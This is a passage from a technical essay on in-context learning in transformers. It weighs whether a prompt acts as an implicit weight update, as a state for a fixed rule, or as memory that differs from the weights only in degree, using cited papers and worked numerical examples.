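The expression in square brackets is a matrix that multiplies $u$, as a weight matrix would. Each token in the context contributes its value times its key, scaled by a coefficient that depends on the query. A score of 0.1 gives a coefficient of about 1.05, and a score of 2 gives about 3.19. The same rewriting works for the total in the denominator.

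In linear attention, every coefficient is 1, so the matrix is the same for all queries. It equals, up to the step size, the weight change from one gradient step in the earlier construction when the weights start at zero, the keys are the inputs and the values are the targets.

### Each token as a training step

So far the whole context corresponds to one change of weights. Dherin and colleagues also followed what happens as the context grows one token at a time. Let $a_i$ be the attention output for the query when the context contains its first $i$ tokens, and let $W_i$ be the weights that would reproduce the effect of those tokens. One more token changes the weights by

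$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0\,(a_{i+1} - a_i)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. Suppose the context in the numerical example has two tokens, and the attention output goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4) after the first and to (1, 1) after the second. The lower-left weight then goes from 0 to 0.4 to 1. A token that does not move the attention output causes no change.

Dherin and colleagues showed that these changes have the form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of $1/\lVert a \rVert^2$ and a separate loss for each token:

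$$L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top} W), \qquad \Delta_i = W_0\,(a_i - a_{i+1})\,a^{\top}$$

The trace multiplies each weight by the matching entry of $\Delta_i$ and adds the results. In the example, the second token's loss is −0.6 times the lower-left weight. Its slope is −0.6 everywhere and the learning rate is 1, so one step raises that weight by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1. Dherin and colleagues compare this to online gradient descent, which takes one step for each training item as it arrives.

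These losses are linear, unlike the squared error in the regression examples. Gradient descent on a squared error slows down as it nears the minimum, but a linear loss such as −0.6 times a weight has no minimum, because a larger weight always gives a lower loss. The descent stops only because each token's loss is used for one step and the context then runs out.

Dherin and colleagues measured the size of the steps in a regression model, averaged over 100 trials, and found that they shrank towards zero as the model read more examples. They interpret this as convergence. But softmax attention would produce some of the shrinkage without any learning, because its output is a weighted average, and adding an item usually changes an average less when the average already includes many items.

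### Checks on regression models

Dherin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to do linear regression from examples in the prompt, much as Garg and colleagues had. The largest had ten blocks with eight attention heads each, and read 100 examples of a linear function of two numbers. The researchers compared its predictions from the full prompt with its predictions from the query alone after changing the weights and biases in every block. The predictions agreed to about $10^{-6}$, roughly the size expected of rounding errors. In an earlier test with one block, the losses from the two methods also matched at every saved stage of training.

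This agreement confirms that the formulas and the code are right, but a theorem guarantees it, so it is not evidence about how transformers learn. A comparison with actual fine-tuning was more informative. Dherin and colleagues took a one-block model they had trained on regression and fine-tuned its MLP weight matrix on examples of a new linear function, one at a time, measuring the error on a test query after each step. They then returned to the original weights and computed the implicit update for a prompt with the same examples in the same order. Averaged over 100 trials, the test loss fell similarly under both methods.

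By the theorem, the loss with the implicit update equals the loss of the unchanged model when it has the prompt. The experiment therefore compares in-context learning with fine-tuning, and both learned the function at a similar rate. But two methods can have similar loss curves and still change the weights in different ways. The task was also easy, because the model had to find just two unknown numbers and had been trained only on problems of the same type.

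### Current language models

The treatment of the skip connection relied on the final bias, but many current language models have no bias terms. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) found other parameters that could be used instead. They began with Google's Gemma family of models.

Gemma's MLP multiplies its input vector by two separate matrices. It applies a nonlinear function to the first result, multiplies this entry by entry with the second result, and uses a third matrix to produce a vector as long as a token's vector. The block then normalises this output, rescaling it so that its entries have a typical size of 1, and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Finally, it adds the vector that bypassed the MLP.

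Both input matrices can take the same kind of rank-one change as $W$. The scales can make up for the shift in the vector that bypasses the MLP. If entry $j$ shifts by $\delta_j$ and its normalised output is $h_j$, the scale for that entry must change by $\delta_j / h_j$. With a shift of 0.6 and an output of 0.3, the scale rises by 2. With an output of 0.001 it would have to rise by 600, and with an output of zero no change of scale would work.

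Goldwaser and colleagues then stated general conditions for an exact change to exist. They divided the MLP into an inner and an outer part:

- The inner part must be *input-controllable*: for any change in its input, some change in its parameters has the same effect on its output. Any MLP that starts by multiplying a nonzero input by weight matrices meets this condition, by the same argument as for $W$.
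- The outer part must be *output-controllable*: for a given input, some change in its parameters can add any desired vector to its output.

Input controllability deals with the context's effect through the MLP, and output controllability with its effect around the MLP. Most common designs meet both conditions, but they differ in which parameters of the outer part can absorb the shift:

| Outer part of the block | Example | Change that absorbs the shift $\delta$ |
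|---|---|---|
| Bias | The original transformer | Add $\delta$ to the bias |
| Weight matrix | Llama, Falcon | A rank-one change to the matrix |
| Scales after normalisation | Gemma | Change each scale by $\delta_j / h_j$ |
| Several MLPs, or *experts*, with a router that weights their outputs | Mixtral | Add $\delta$, divided by the sum of the router's weights, to each active expert's output |

In some models, such as GPT-J, the MLP runs in parallel with attention instead of after it. The MLP's input in each block is then the same with or without the context, so its output parameters have to account for the whole change in attention.

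The conditions can fail if a block ends in a normalisation without trainable scales, because the length of the MLP's output then has a fixed upper limit and the MLP cannot compensate for a large enough shift. Goldwaser and colleagues proved this, but noted that no model in use has such a design.

They tested the method by asking a Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters for a one-sentence Martian weather forecast in the voice of an irritated robot. For every token of the reply, they computed new weights that absorbed the prompt and the reply so far, then ran the changed model without either as context. They compared its most likely next token with the original model's. If the tokens differed, they recorded the mismatch and continued from the original model's token, so both models always had the same history.

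Every token matched in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, but 87.5% matched in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three. The mismatches came from dividing by small outputs. A more stable version of the method puts most of the shift into the MLP's last matrix and only a small remainder into the scales, and with it every token matched in bfloat16 too. Falcon-7B, which has no normalisation at the end of its MLP, matched every token in both formats without this change. The method also worked on four other text prompts and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

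The equivalence holds for working language models and ordinary requests, which strengthens the case for the temporary-change view. Describing the Martian weather prompt as regression would require identifying inputs and targets in it, but the equivalence does not require this.

The changes also resemble ones that engineers make on purpose. Kevin Meng and colleagues' ROME method inserts a fact into a model by making a rank-one change to an MLP matrix. LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method, restricts weight changes to low-rank matrices. A firm that has moved offices could put its new address into a model by a permanent rank-one edit, or put it in the prompt and get the effect of a temporary one. On the temporary-change view, both methods alter the machine, but for different lengths of time. This avoids an oddity of the machine-table mapping, on which the edit produces a new machine but the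 prompt only puts the old one in a new state.

### Is the gradient form only algebra?

The main objection concerns the claim that the implicit updates are a kind of gradient descent. One can describe any sequence of numbers in this way. Suppose a room's temperature is 20 degrees at noon, 23 at one o'clock and 19 at two. If $w$ is the temperature, the first change is a gradient step on the loss $-3w$, and the second is a step on the loss $4w$, both with a learning rate of 1. The room has not learned anything. The same method works for any sequence of matrices:

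$$L_i(W) = -\operatorname{trace}\big((W_{i+1} - W_i)^{\top} W\big)$$

A gradient step on this loss, again with a learning rate of 1, always leads from $W_i$ to $W_{i+1}$. Dherin and colleagues' losses are of this type. Each token's loss already contains the change that the token will cause, so a step on it must produce that change. The loss does not contain the correct answer to the query.

In another result from their paper, tokens move into the weights one at a time from the front of the prompt, while the remaining tokens stay as text and the output stays the same. Each step multiplies the current weights by a matrix $M_i$ that depends on the shift token $i$ causes, so the process ends at $W_0 M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n$. An earlier version of the paper said that gradient updates cannot in general represent this sequence. That is true if one loss must give the right step for whatever weights the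 process has reached. But if each step can have its own linear loss, as in the token-by-token result, any sequence of weights is gradient descent, including this one.

The second part of the objection is that the identity also holds for an untrained network. Given a prompt, a transformer with random weights produces nonsense, and the formula gives a weight change that produces exactly the same nonsense without the prompt. The identity therefore cannot distinguish a model that learns from its context from one that does not.

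In the June 2026 version of their paper, Dherin and colleagues respond to the objection that the gradient form is only algebra. They accept that the identity holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. They also show that with linear attention, the implicit update equals one full-batch gradient step, which uses all the examples at once.

The linear-attention result is the stronger part of the response. The loss in that case is a squared error, which has a minimum. The data in the context define this loss, so it does not have to be constructed afterwards from the network's next step. But the result does not carry over directly to the softmax attention in most language models, where the coefficients in the matrix depend on the query.

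Linear attention takes the same formal step even when its weights are random. The sum of values times keys is a gradient step towards predicting the values from the keys, whatever those vectors contain. In an untrained network, the keys and values are random transformations of the tokens, so learning to predict one from the other doesn't help with the task. The step helps only if the keys represent the inputs and the values represent the errors to be corrected. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training on regression produces weight matrices that give such keys and values, so their experiments provide evidence of learning that the identity alone does not.

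Goldwaser and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original theorem, write that the implicit updates are "not merely algebraic rearrangements", and support this by deriving a gradient form for Llama and Gemma blocks. However, their losses are also linear and contain the shifts that the context will cause, so the objection to the original losses applies equally to these. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that the existence of an equivalent weight change does not show that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm when it runs.

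### What is left of the view

The claim that a prompt temporarily changes the weights does not depend on the gradient form. It needs only the identity, which is exact. But identities of this kind are also easy to find in systems where nobody would say the weights had changed. Suppose a calculator multiplies its main input by 3 and then adds a second number, the context. With a main input of 2 and a context of 4, it gives 10, as would a calculator that multiplies by 5 and has no context. With a main input of 4 and the same context, it gives 16, so the calculator without a context would have to multiply by 4. Both descriptions are correct, but they give no reason to think that entering a context changes how the first calculator multiplies.

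It is also unclear which weights a prompt is supposed to change. Dherin and colleagues' formula gives the smallest change to a matrix that someone has already chosen. The key-value identity puts the change in the attention layer instead. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates would give the same output, and that in theory the parameters of the last block alone could absorb the whole context. When they tried this, rounding errors made it unreliable, but changing only the last few blocks worked well. They preferred to spread the change over all the blocks to keep it small, and to use rank-one changes because these are simple to interpret. These preferences are good reasons for choosing a description, but not evidence that the model itself makes one change rather than another. Fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because anyone can compare the stored weights before and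 after.

A defender could reply that the choice of description does not matter, because the weights are important only for what they make the model do. This reply makes the view easier to defend but weaker. The view is then only that a prompt has the same effect on a prediction as some change of weights would have, and even people who think the weights are a fixed rule can accept that.

The weaker claim is still useful because it lets researchers measure prompts in the same terms as weight changes. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) does this for systems in which several language models work together and an algorithm repeatedly revises their prompts. It treats each revision as an implicit weight update and proves an upper bound on the update's size that falls as the revisions continue. The proof assumes that the prompts become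 more stable over time and does not depend on whether the weights really change.

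## The view that the weights are a fixed rule and the context is the state it acts on

On the traditional view, the weights are a fixed rule and a prompt only puts the model in a new state. We can also describe the prompt as a temporary change of weights, but we don't have to. On this view, the implicit weight update is just another way of writing down what the rule does in that state.

Two arguments support this view. First, the mathematics that lets us describe in-context learning as a change in the weights lets us describe it equally well as a fixed rule acting on the context. Second, computer science has a long-established example in the universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine without changing its own table of rules.

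### One function, several groupings

A model's output depends on its weights $W$, the context $C$ and the query $q$. There are at least two ways to group them:

$$F(W, C, q) = f_W(C, q) = g_{W,C}(q)$$

Here $f_W$ is a single function of the context and the query, and it stays fixed once training ends. The function $g_{W,C}$ takes only the query, and there is a different one for every context. Both give the same outputs, so measuring them cannot show which grouping is right. The temporary-change view uses the second grouping and writes each new function as the original network with altered weights.

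Block's parity machine allows the same choice. The usual description gives it one table and two states. Someone could instead describe it as two devices, one in S1 that answers "Odd" to a "1" and one in S2 that answers "Even", with each "1" replacing one device with the other. Every machine with a memory can be regrouped this way. If regrouping were enough to show that a prompt changes a model's rule, it would also show that inputs constantly change the rules of all these machines, which would erase the difference between a table and a state.

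A third grouping holds the context and query fixed and lets the weights vary. Engineers use it during training, when they treat the loss as a function of the weights, but they do not conclude that the weights are the model's input. They choose the grouping that suits the job, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer any one grouping.

### A machine that runs other machines

In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) use a simple Turing machine called INVERT, which turns every 0 on its tape into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Its table has three lines:

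| State | Reads | Writes | Next state | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q0 | 0 | 1 | Q0 | Right |
| Q0 | 1 | 0 | Q0 | Right |
| Q0 | blank | blank | Q1 (halt) | Right |

Starting with 11001100, INVERT takes nine steps to produce 00110011 and halt. A universal machine can do the same job if its tape holds a coded copy of these three lines as well as the eight symbols. For each of INVERT's steps, it finds the line that matches INVERT's current state and symbol, and makes the change that line specifies. Replacing the three lines with another machine's table makes the universal machine imitate that machine instead. This may completely change what it does to the eight symbols, but its own table stays the same.

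There are therefore two correct descriptions of the universal machine, each with its own rule and state. The same is true of a language model that follows instructions:

| Level | Rule | State |
|---|---|---|
| Universal machine | Its own table | Everything on its tape, including the copy of INVERT's table |
| INVERT | The three lines on the tape | Q0 or Q1, the eight symbols and the current position |
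| Language model | The weights | The whole context, including instructions and examples |
| Task set by the prompt | The instructions and examples | The query and the answer so far |

On this account, a prompt can introduce a new rule at the upper level, and that rule is part of the state at the lower level.

Lima and colleagues tested how well language models can act as the universal machine. They gave four models the tables and tapes of 116 randomly generated machines, which needed between 8 and 128 steps to halt. They asked for one step at a time and ended each run at the first mistake. Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but from step 60 onwards, fewer than a quarter of its runs that should have lasted that long were still free of mistakes. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 steps.

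In half of the runs, the researchers removed the earlier steps from the context and showed the model only the table and the current tape, which are all a Turing machine needs to determine its next step. Yet the models were more accurate overall when they could also see the earlier steps. Lima and colleagues suspect that the explanations the models had written for those steps helped them with the next one. The upper-level description therefore fits these models only approximately, because their behaviour also depends on parts of the context that the simulated machine does not use.

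### Theorems about fixed transformers

For idealised transformers, the analogy is exact. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single finite transformer that can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each one. The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes, A and B. Its instructions can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. In plain words, a program that flips the current symbol on tape A would be:

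```
0: if A holds 1, go to 3
1: write 1 on A
2: halt
3: write 0 on A
4: halt
```

The transformer runs the program by writing a chain of thought that records each step, so it can always work out the machine's current state. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers without a chain of thought cannot even compute parity, which Block's machine computes with two states.

Qiu and colleagues also ruled out some trivial explanations. The transformer cannot have memorised every computable function, because there are infinitely many and it has finitely many parameters. The prompt cannot simply list the answers, because it is finite and a function can have infinitely many inputs. However, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and replaces softmax attention with attention to only the highest-scoring tokens. The proof also constructs the weights, so it does not show that training would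 produce them.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a narrower result for ordinary softmax attention in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*. Two attention layers with frozen weights can imitate, as closely as desired, a broad class of algorithms that a single attention layer could carry out with its own weights. The class includes ridge regression and a step of gradient descent. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, they flattened the target layer's matrices $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ into one list of numbers and wrote it into the prompt's tokens, so changing the list changes the algorithm.

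Matrices of this kind are the fixed weights that make a layer take a gradient step in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, whereas in Hu and colleagues' construction they are part of the context, and other weights read them. But Hu and colleagues' prompt consists of specially chosen vectors, so we can infer little from the theorem about what instructions in ordinary language do.

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that a prompt can hold all the weights of a virtual neural network, which a fixed transformer then runs. The number of prompt tokens required is at most the sum of the ranks of the virtual network's weight matrices. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* shows that prompts for simple programs can be combined so that the same fixed transformer runs a longer program made from them.

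### Programs outside the prompt

In these theorems, the weights interpret a program and the context contains it. Other universal transformers divide the work differently.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found a system prompt, a text placed before every input, that makes Meta's Llama 4 correctly apply all 1,857 rules of a universal system. Each rule turns two symbols into one or two others. Software gives the model two symbols at a time from a string that acts as the tape, then adds the model's output to its end. The system prompt is the same at every step, so the machine table here consists of the weights and part of the context.

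Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a code for translating the symbols into and out of a form the network could use. Networks above a certain size applied all 1,857 rules correctly too. The researchers concluded that training makes a language model easier to program but does not expand what it can compute. Since random networks can have both universality and the implicit weight update, neither is evidence of learning.

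*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) describes a transformer whose program is stored in some of its parameters. The rest of the transformer is fixed, and it can imitate any transformer of a given size once someone encodes that transformer's weights in the *embedding matrix*, which turns tokens into the network's first vectors. Engineers normally count this matrix among a model's weights, but here it holds the program, like the tape of a universal Turing machine. Almost any random transformer can serve as the fixed part if its vectors are long enough. The length the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of layers, so with two attention heads, ten more layers make the vectors about a thousand times as long. The proof also doesn't hold for transformers with standard layer normalisation.

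*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a transformer that copies a program encoded in its weights into the context and runs it there, with the same behaviour as the original. All of these systems have a clear line between the interpreter and the program, but it does not always fall between the weights and the context.

### Which level a functionalist should use

By functionalist standards, INVERT is as real as the universal machine that runs it, because INVERT's table would still have correctly predicted what happened to the symbols on the tape if they had been different. The labels on Block's bucket of water do not support predictions of this kind.

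The right level therefore depends on what needs explaining. Treating the weights as the rule helps explain how a model can follow thousands of different prompts, because the weights are the same in every case. To explain why the model turned "wi!nd&ow" into "window" instead of translating it into French, it is better to look at the rule in the prompt, though this works only while the prompt controls the output. When a model in Lima and colleagues' experiment made a mistake, it stopped behaving like the machine in its prompt.

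A functionalist has a good reason to use the upper level for mental states. Suppose a universal machine simulated an organism in pain. On machine-state functionalism, the pain would be a state in the organism's table. The universal machine's own table would be the same whether it was simulating the organism or INVERT, so we couldn't learn anything about the pain from it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the upper level when they discuss language agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's written description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the residents and asked what activities they would like. All the agents ran on the same language model, GPT-3.5, but they had different written backstories, goals and memories, and so different desires. The fixed-rule view correctly describes the model as one rule in many states, but it gives no reason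 to attribute beliefs and desires to the model instead of the agents.

### The Bayesian account

If a prompt does not change the model's rule, it may seem puzzling that examples improve its performance. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggested that the model already allows for many tasks and uses the examples to infer which one applies. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In symbols,

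$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Training fixes the *prior*, the probability of each task before the model reads a prompt. The prompt then determines the *posterior*, $p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$.

Suppose one in five lists in the training text is a nationality list and the rest are occupation lists. A name is followed by the person's nationality 90% of the time in nationality lists and 10% of the time in occupation lists. After "Albert Einstein was German", the model multiplies each prior by the probability of seeing a nationality, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The posterior probability of a nationality list is 0.18/0.26, or 69%.

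| Examples read | Probability that this is a nationality list | Probability that the next answer is a nationality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The priors of 0.2 and 0.8 and the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 never change. The improvement in the last column comes entirely from *conditioning*, which means working out what follows from fixed probabilities and new evidence, although anyone who saw only that column would say the model was learning to give nationalities. Fine-tuning could change the priors themselves.

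Any language model, even an untrained one, conditions on its context in a trivial sense. Its next-token probabilities define a fixed probability for every complete text, and its predictions are conditional probabilities under that distribution. The Bayesian account makes the stronger claim that a model's predictions match a weighted mixture of the tasks in its training data, and this claim needs evidence.

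Xie and colleagues proved a version of it for training text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, random processes that pass through unseen states and produce a token from each. The main difficulty is that prompts do not look like training text. A prompt listing people's nationalities might put "Mahatma Gandhi" directly after "German", but a biography is unlikely to do so because it might give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The proof assumes that each example provides more information about the task than these odd transitions obscure, and that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly.

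They then trained small networks on artificial text with five underlying tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with the length of each example. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one task or when the prompt used a task absent from training. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention layers, also learned in context and did better than the transformers. In one comparison, an LSTM scored about 96% and the largest transformer about 85%. This kind of in-context learning therefore does not depend on the attention layers that carry out gradient steps in the earlier constructions.

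Later work broadened the account. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes in-context learning as a network selecting among hypotheses in its activations, which can make its predictions change suddenly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from artificial tasks to large language models.

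### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts compete only if they are meant to explain the same thing. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation to language models. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementation level covers how it is physically built. Bayesian inference is a computational-level account, and gradient descent is an algorithmic one.

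Linear regression shows how they can fit together. Suppose a linear model's true weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each target includes noise with variance 1. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), Bayes' rule gives an expected weight of

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 1} = \frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67$$

This is the same as ridge regression with a penalty of 1. Gradient descent on the ridge loss also reaches this weight if it takes enough steps. A deep network that worked this way would condition on its context by gradient descent. A one-layer network would usually miss the Bayesian answer, because a single step with a fixed learning rate cannot reach it for every prompt.

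The two accounts compete when training covers only a few tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The *memorising* predictor's prior covers only the tasks that appeared in training, while the *generalising* predictor's prior covers every task in the distribution they came from.

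Suppose half the training tasks had a weight of −1 and half had a weight of 3. Given the same two pairs, the memorising predictor would assign almost all its probability to 3, and would answer 9 for an input of 3. The generalising predictor and gradient descent on the ridge loss would both use a weight of 1.67 and answer 5. A network that answers 9 may be conditioning correctly on its training data, but it is not doing gradient descent on a linear model.

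The transformers behaved in both ways, changing from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks rose. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised first and then switched to memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues used a Bayesian model with three adjustable numbers to predict the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. This is strong evidence for the account at the computational level, but because the Bayesian model ignores the weights, it does not show which algorithm the transformers used.

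### Equal outputs from different processes

A calculator and a printed multiplication table both give 56 for 7 × 8, but in different ways. This difference matters to functionalists, who consider two systems alike only if their parts affect one another in matching ways and the systems would also have matched on other inputs. The implicit weight update does poorly on both conditions.

Dherin and colleagues state that the implicit weight update belongs to a "different computation that is never performed on the hardware". Its formula uses the difference between attention's output with and without the context, while an ordinary forward pass computes only the output with it. The updates also do not build on one another as training steps do. In fine-tuning, altering the weights after the second step would usually change the third, because its gradient depends on the current weights. Implicit updates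 produce no stored weights that could be altered between the second token and the third.

The second test can use the numerical example from the discussion of the rank-one formula. In that example, attention's output for the query is (1, 0) without the context, and the changed weights turn it into (2, 1), which reproduces the context's effect. Suppose that for another query, attention's output is (0, 1) without the context and (0, 2) with it. The original weights give (0, 2) with the context. Without the context, the changed weights give (0, 1), the same as the original weights would, so the update leaves out the context's effect on this query.

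A defender of the temporary-change view could compute a new update for each query, as Goldwaser and colleagues did for each token of their Martian weather forecast. The outputs would then always match. But computing each update requires running the original weights on the full context, so any system that gets every query right this way still contains the original fixed rule.

Von Oswald and colleagues' construction for regression passes the second test. A single change to the linear model's weight accounts for the layer's predictions on every query. If someone changes a target in the prompt, the predictions shift just as they would after a gradient step on the changed data. A functionalist could reasonably say that this layer implements a small learner, even though the layer's own weights are fixed and it never computes the learner's new weight.

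### A fixed rule that contains a learner

The main difficulty for the fixed-rule view is that a fixed rule can contain a learner. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) describes a transformer that trains a smaller model, whose weights and training data are in the transformer's input. The transformer runs repeatedly to carry out gradient descent on those weights, and it can do this for a linear model or a two-layer neural network. The smaller model gets better at its task while the transformer's own weights stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that "a fixed network can behave like an adaptive learner". The transformer's rule is therefore fixed, but we can't infer from this that the knowledge in the whole system is fixed too.

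Ordinary training also applies a fixed rule to a changing state. The training program repeats the gradient-descent update, and the program itself does not change. The language model's weights are data in the computer's memory, so training changes only the computer's state. If a system with a fixed rule could not learn, language models would learn nothing from training either.

Someone who holds the fixed-rule view might reply that a prompt can teach a model only what its weights allow. Xie and colleagues' networks did fail on tasks absent from their training. But training can likewise teach a network only what its design allows. For example, a linear model cannot fit a curve, however long it trains.

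## The view that parameters and context differ only in degree

Training and prompting both write information into numbers that the model uses later. On the third view, parameters and context are therefore memories of the same general kind. They differ only in how often the system writes to them, how long the contents last and how many predictions they affect.

The case for this view, like the case for the temporary-change view, starts with algebra. But it has more support, because engineers have built networks between the two extremes, including some that store new weights roughly every thousand tokens while processing text.

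### Weights that change as a network reads

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts discussed connections that change with use, and proposed that loops among fixed connections could replace them. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe the later history of the alternative, letting some weights change.

In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection a slow weight and a fast weight and added the two. The weights had different learning rates, but the same gradient descent trained both, so the network could not learn how its fast weights should change. Jürgen Schmidhuber solved this in the early 1990s with two networks, one slow and one fast. The slow network reads the input and outputs changes to the fast network's weights. Gradient descent trains the slow network over many sequences. The fast weights change at every step within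 a sequence and act as short-term memory.

A weight matrix usually has too many entries for a network to output a change to each one. Schmidhuber's slow network could instead output two vectors, whose outer product (a column times a row) is a whole matrix. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention does the same thing:

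$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t$$

Each token adds the outer product of its value and key to the matrix $W$, and the layer multiplies $W$ by the token's query vector to read from it. The slow weights are the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries.

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the regression example show how this works. If the keys are the inputs and the values are the targets times a step size of 0.1, the fast weight goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 1. Multiplying it by a query of 3 gives 3, the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. The attention layer in the earlier construction gives the same outputs, but it keeps the pairs and doesn't compute the weight of 1. A fast-weight layer computes and stores that weight, so it can then discard both pairs.

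This equivalence is exact only if the layer has no softmax, or if it replaces the exponential with a product of one function of the key and the same function of the query. An ordinary transformer uses softmax, so it has to keep every key and value. Irie and Gershman point out that softmax makes keeping this longer list worthwhile because it can pick out one item sharply from many. Without softmax, a cache that grows with the text is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size.

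A fixed-size matrix can also fill up. If keys have length $d$, at most $d$ of them can be at right angles to one another, and beyond that number the values start to mix when the layer reads them. Simple addition has a further problem with corrections. If a document gives a firm's old address and later its new one, both under the same key, the layer returns the sum of the two values. Schlag and colleagues therefore used the *delta rule*, which first looks up the value already stored under the key:

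$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

With a key of length 1 and a write strength $\beta_t$ of 1, the new value replaces the old one. This update is also a gradient step on the squared error between the stored value and the new value. The additive rule is a gradient step too, but on a linear loss with no minimum, like the token losses in Dherin and colleagues' theorem. Irie and Gershman derive the update rules of about ten recent architectures from such losses. In Mamba-2, for example, old contents fade because the loss penalizes large weights.

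### Training rewritten as attention

The same algebra works in the other direction. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, considered any linear layer that gradient descent has trained. Each training input $x_t$ changed the layer's weights by an error signal $e_t$ times that input, so the finished layer gives

$$Wx = \Big(W_0 + \sum_t e_t x_t^{\top}\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

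where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. A trained layer is therefore equivalent to an untrained one that attends to everything in its training.

In the regression example, one step of training takes the weight from 0 to 1. The dual form leaves the weight at 0 and stores the pairs (1, 0.2) and (2, 0.4), each an input with its error signal. Multiplying a new input of 3 by the two stored inputs gives scores of 3 and 6, and the output is 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 3, the same as with the trained weight. Mark Aizerman and colleagues published a version of this result for a simpler network in 1964.

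Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is "forgotten" in the dual form, since the list keeps every training input. When a layer seems to have lost something, it has failed to retrieve it. For example, if a new input is at right angles to all the training inputs, every score is zero and the layer gives the same output as it would have before training.

The dual form is far too large for everyday use. For the first MLP matrix in one of GPT-3's layers, each training token would add an input of 12,288 numbers and an error signal of 49,152 numbers. After fewer than 10,000 tokens, these stored inputs and error signals would take up more space than the matrix.

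The dual form can't replace training either, because computing the error signals requires running the training, just as computing the implicit weight update requires reading the prompt. But it removes one argument for treating context as special. If a prompt were a kind of training because its effect can be written as a weight change, then by the same reasoning training, which can be written as attention over examples, would be a kind of prompt.

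### A state that is itself a network

In the architectures above, the fast weights form a single matrix. *Test-time training* layers use a small neural network instead and train it while the model reads. The idea comes from *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024). Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, give the basic rule for a token with vector $x_t$:

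$$\ell_t(W) = \lVert g(\theta_K x_t;\, W) - \theta_V x_t \rVert^2$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad z_t = g(\theta_Q x_t;\, W_t)$$

Here $g$ is the small network and $W$ its weights. The matrices $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$ produce each token's key, value and query, and they stay fixed once ordinary training ends. For each token, the layer computes $g$'s error in predicting the value from the key, takes one gradient step on $W$ to reduce that error, and runs the updated network on the query to produce the output $z_t$.

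Suppose $g$ has one weight, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. After the key 1 with the value 2, the weight is 0.4. For the key 2 with the value 4, the network predicts 0.8, and the error of 3.2 raises the weight to 1.68. If someone had changed the weight to 2 between the two tokens, the second prediction would have been correct and the weight would not have changed again.

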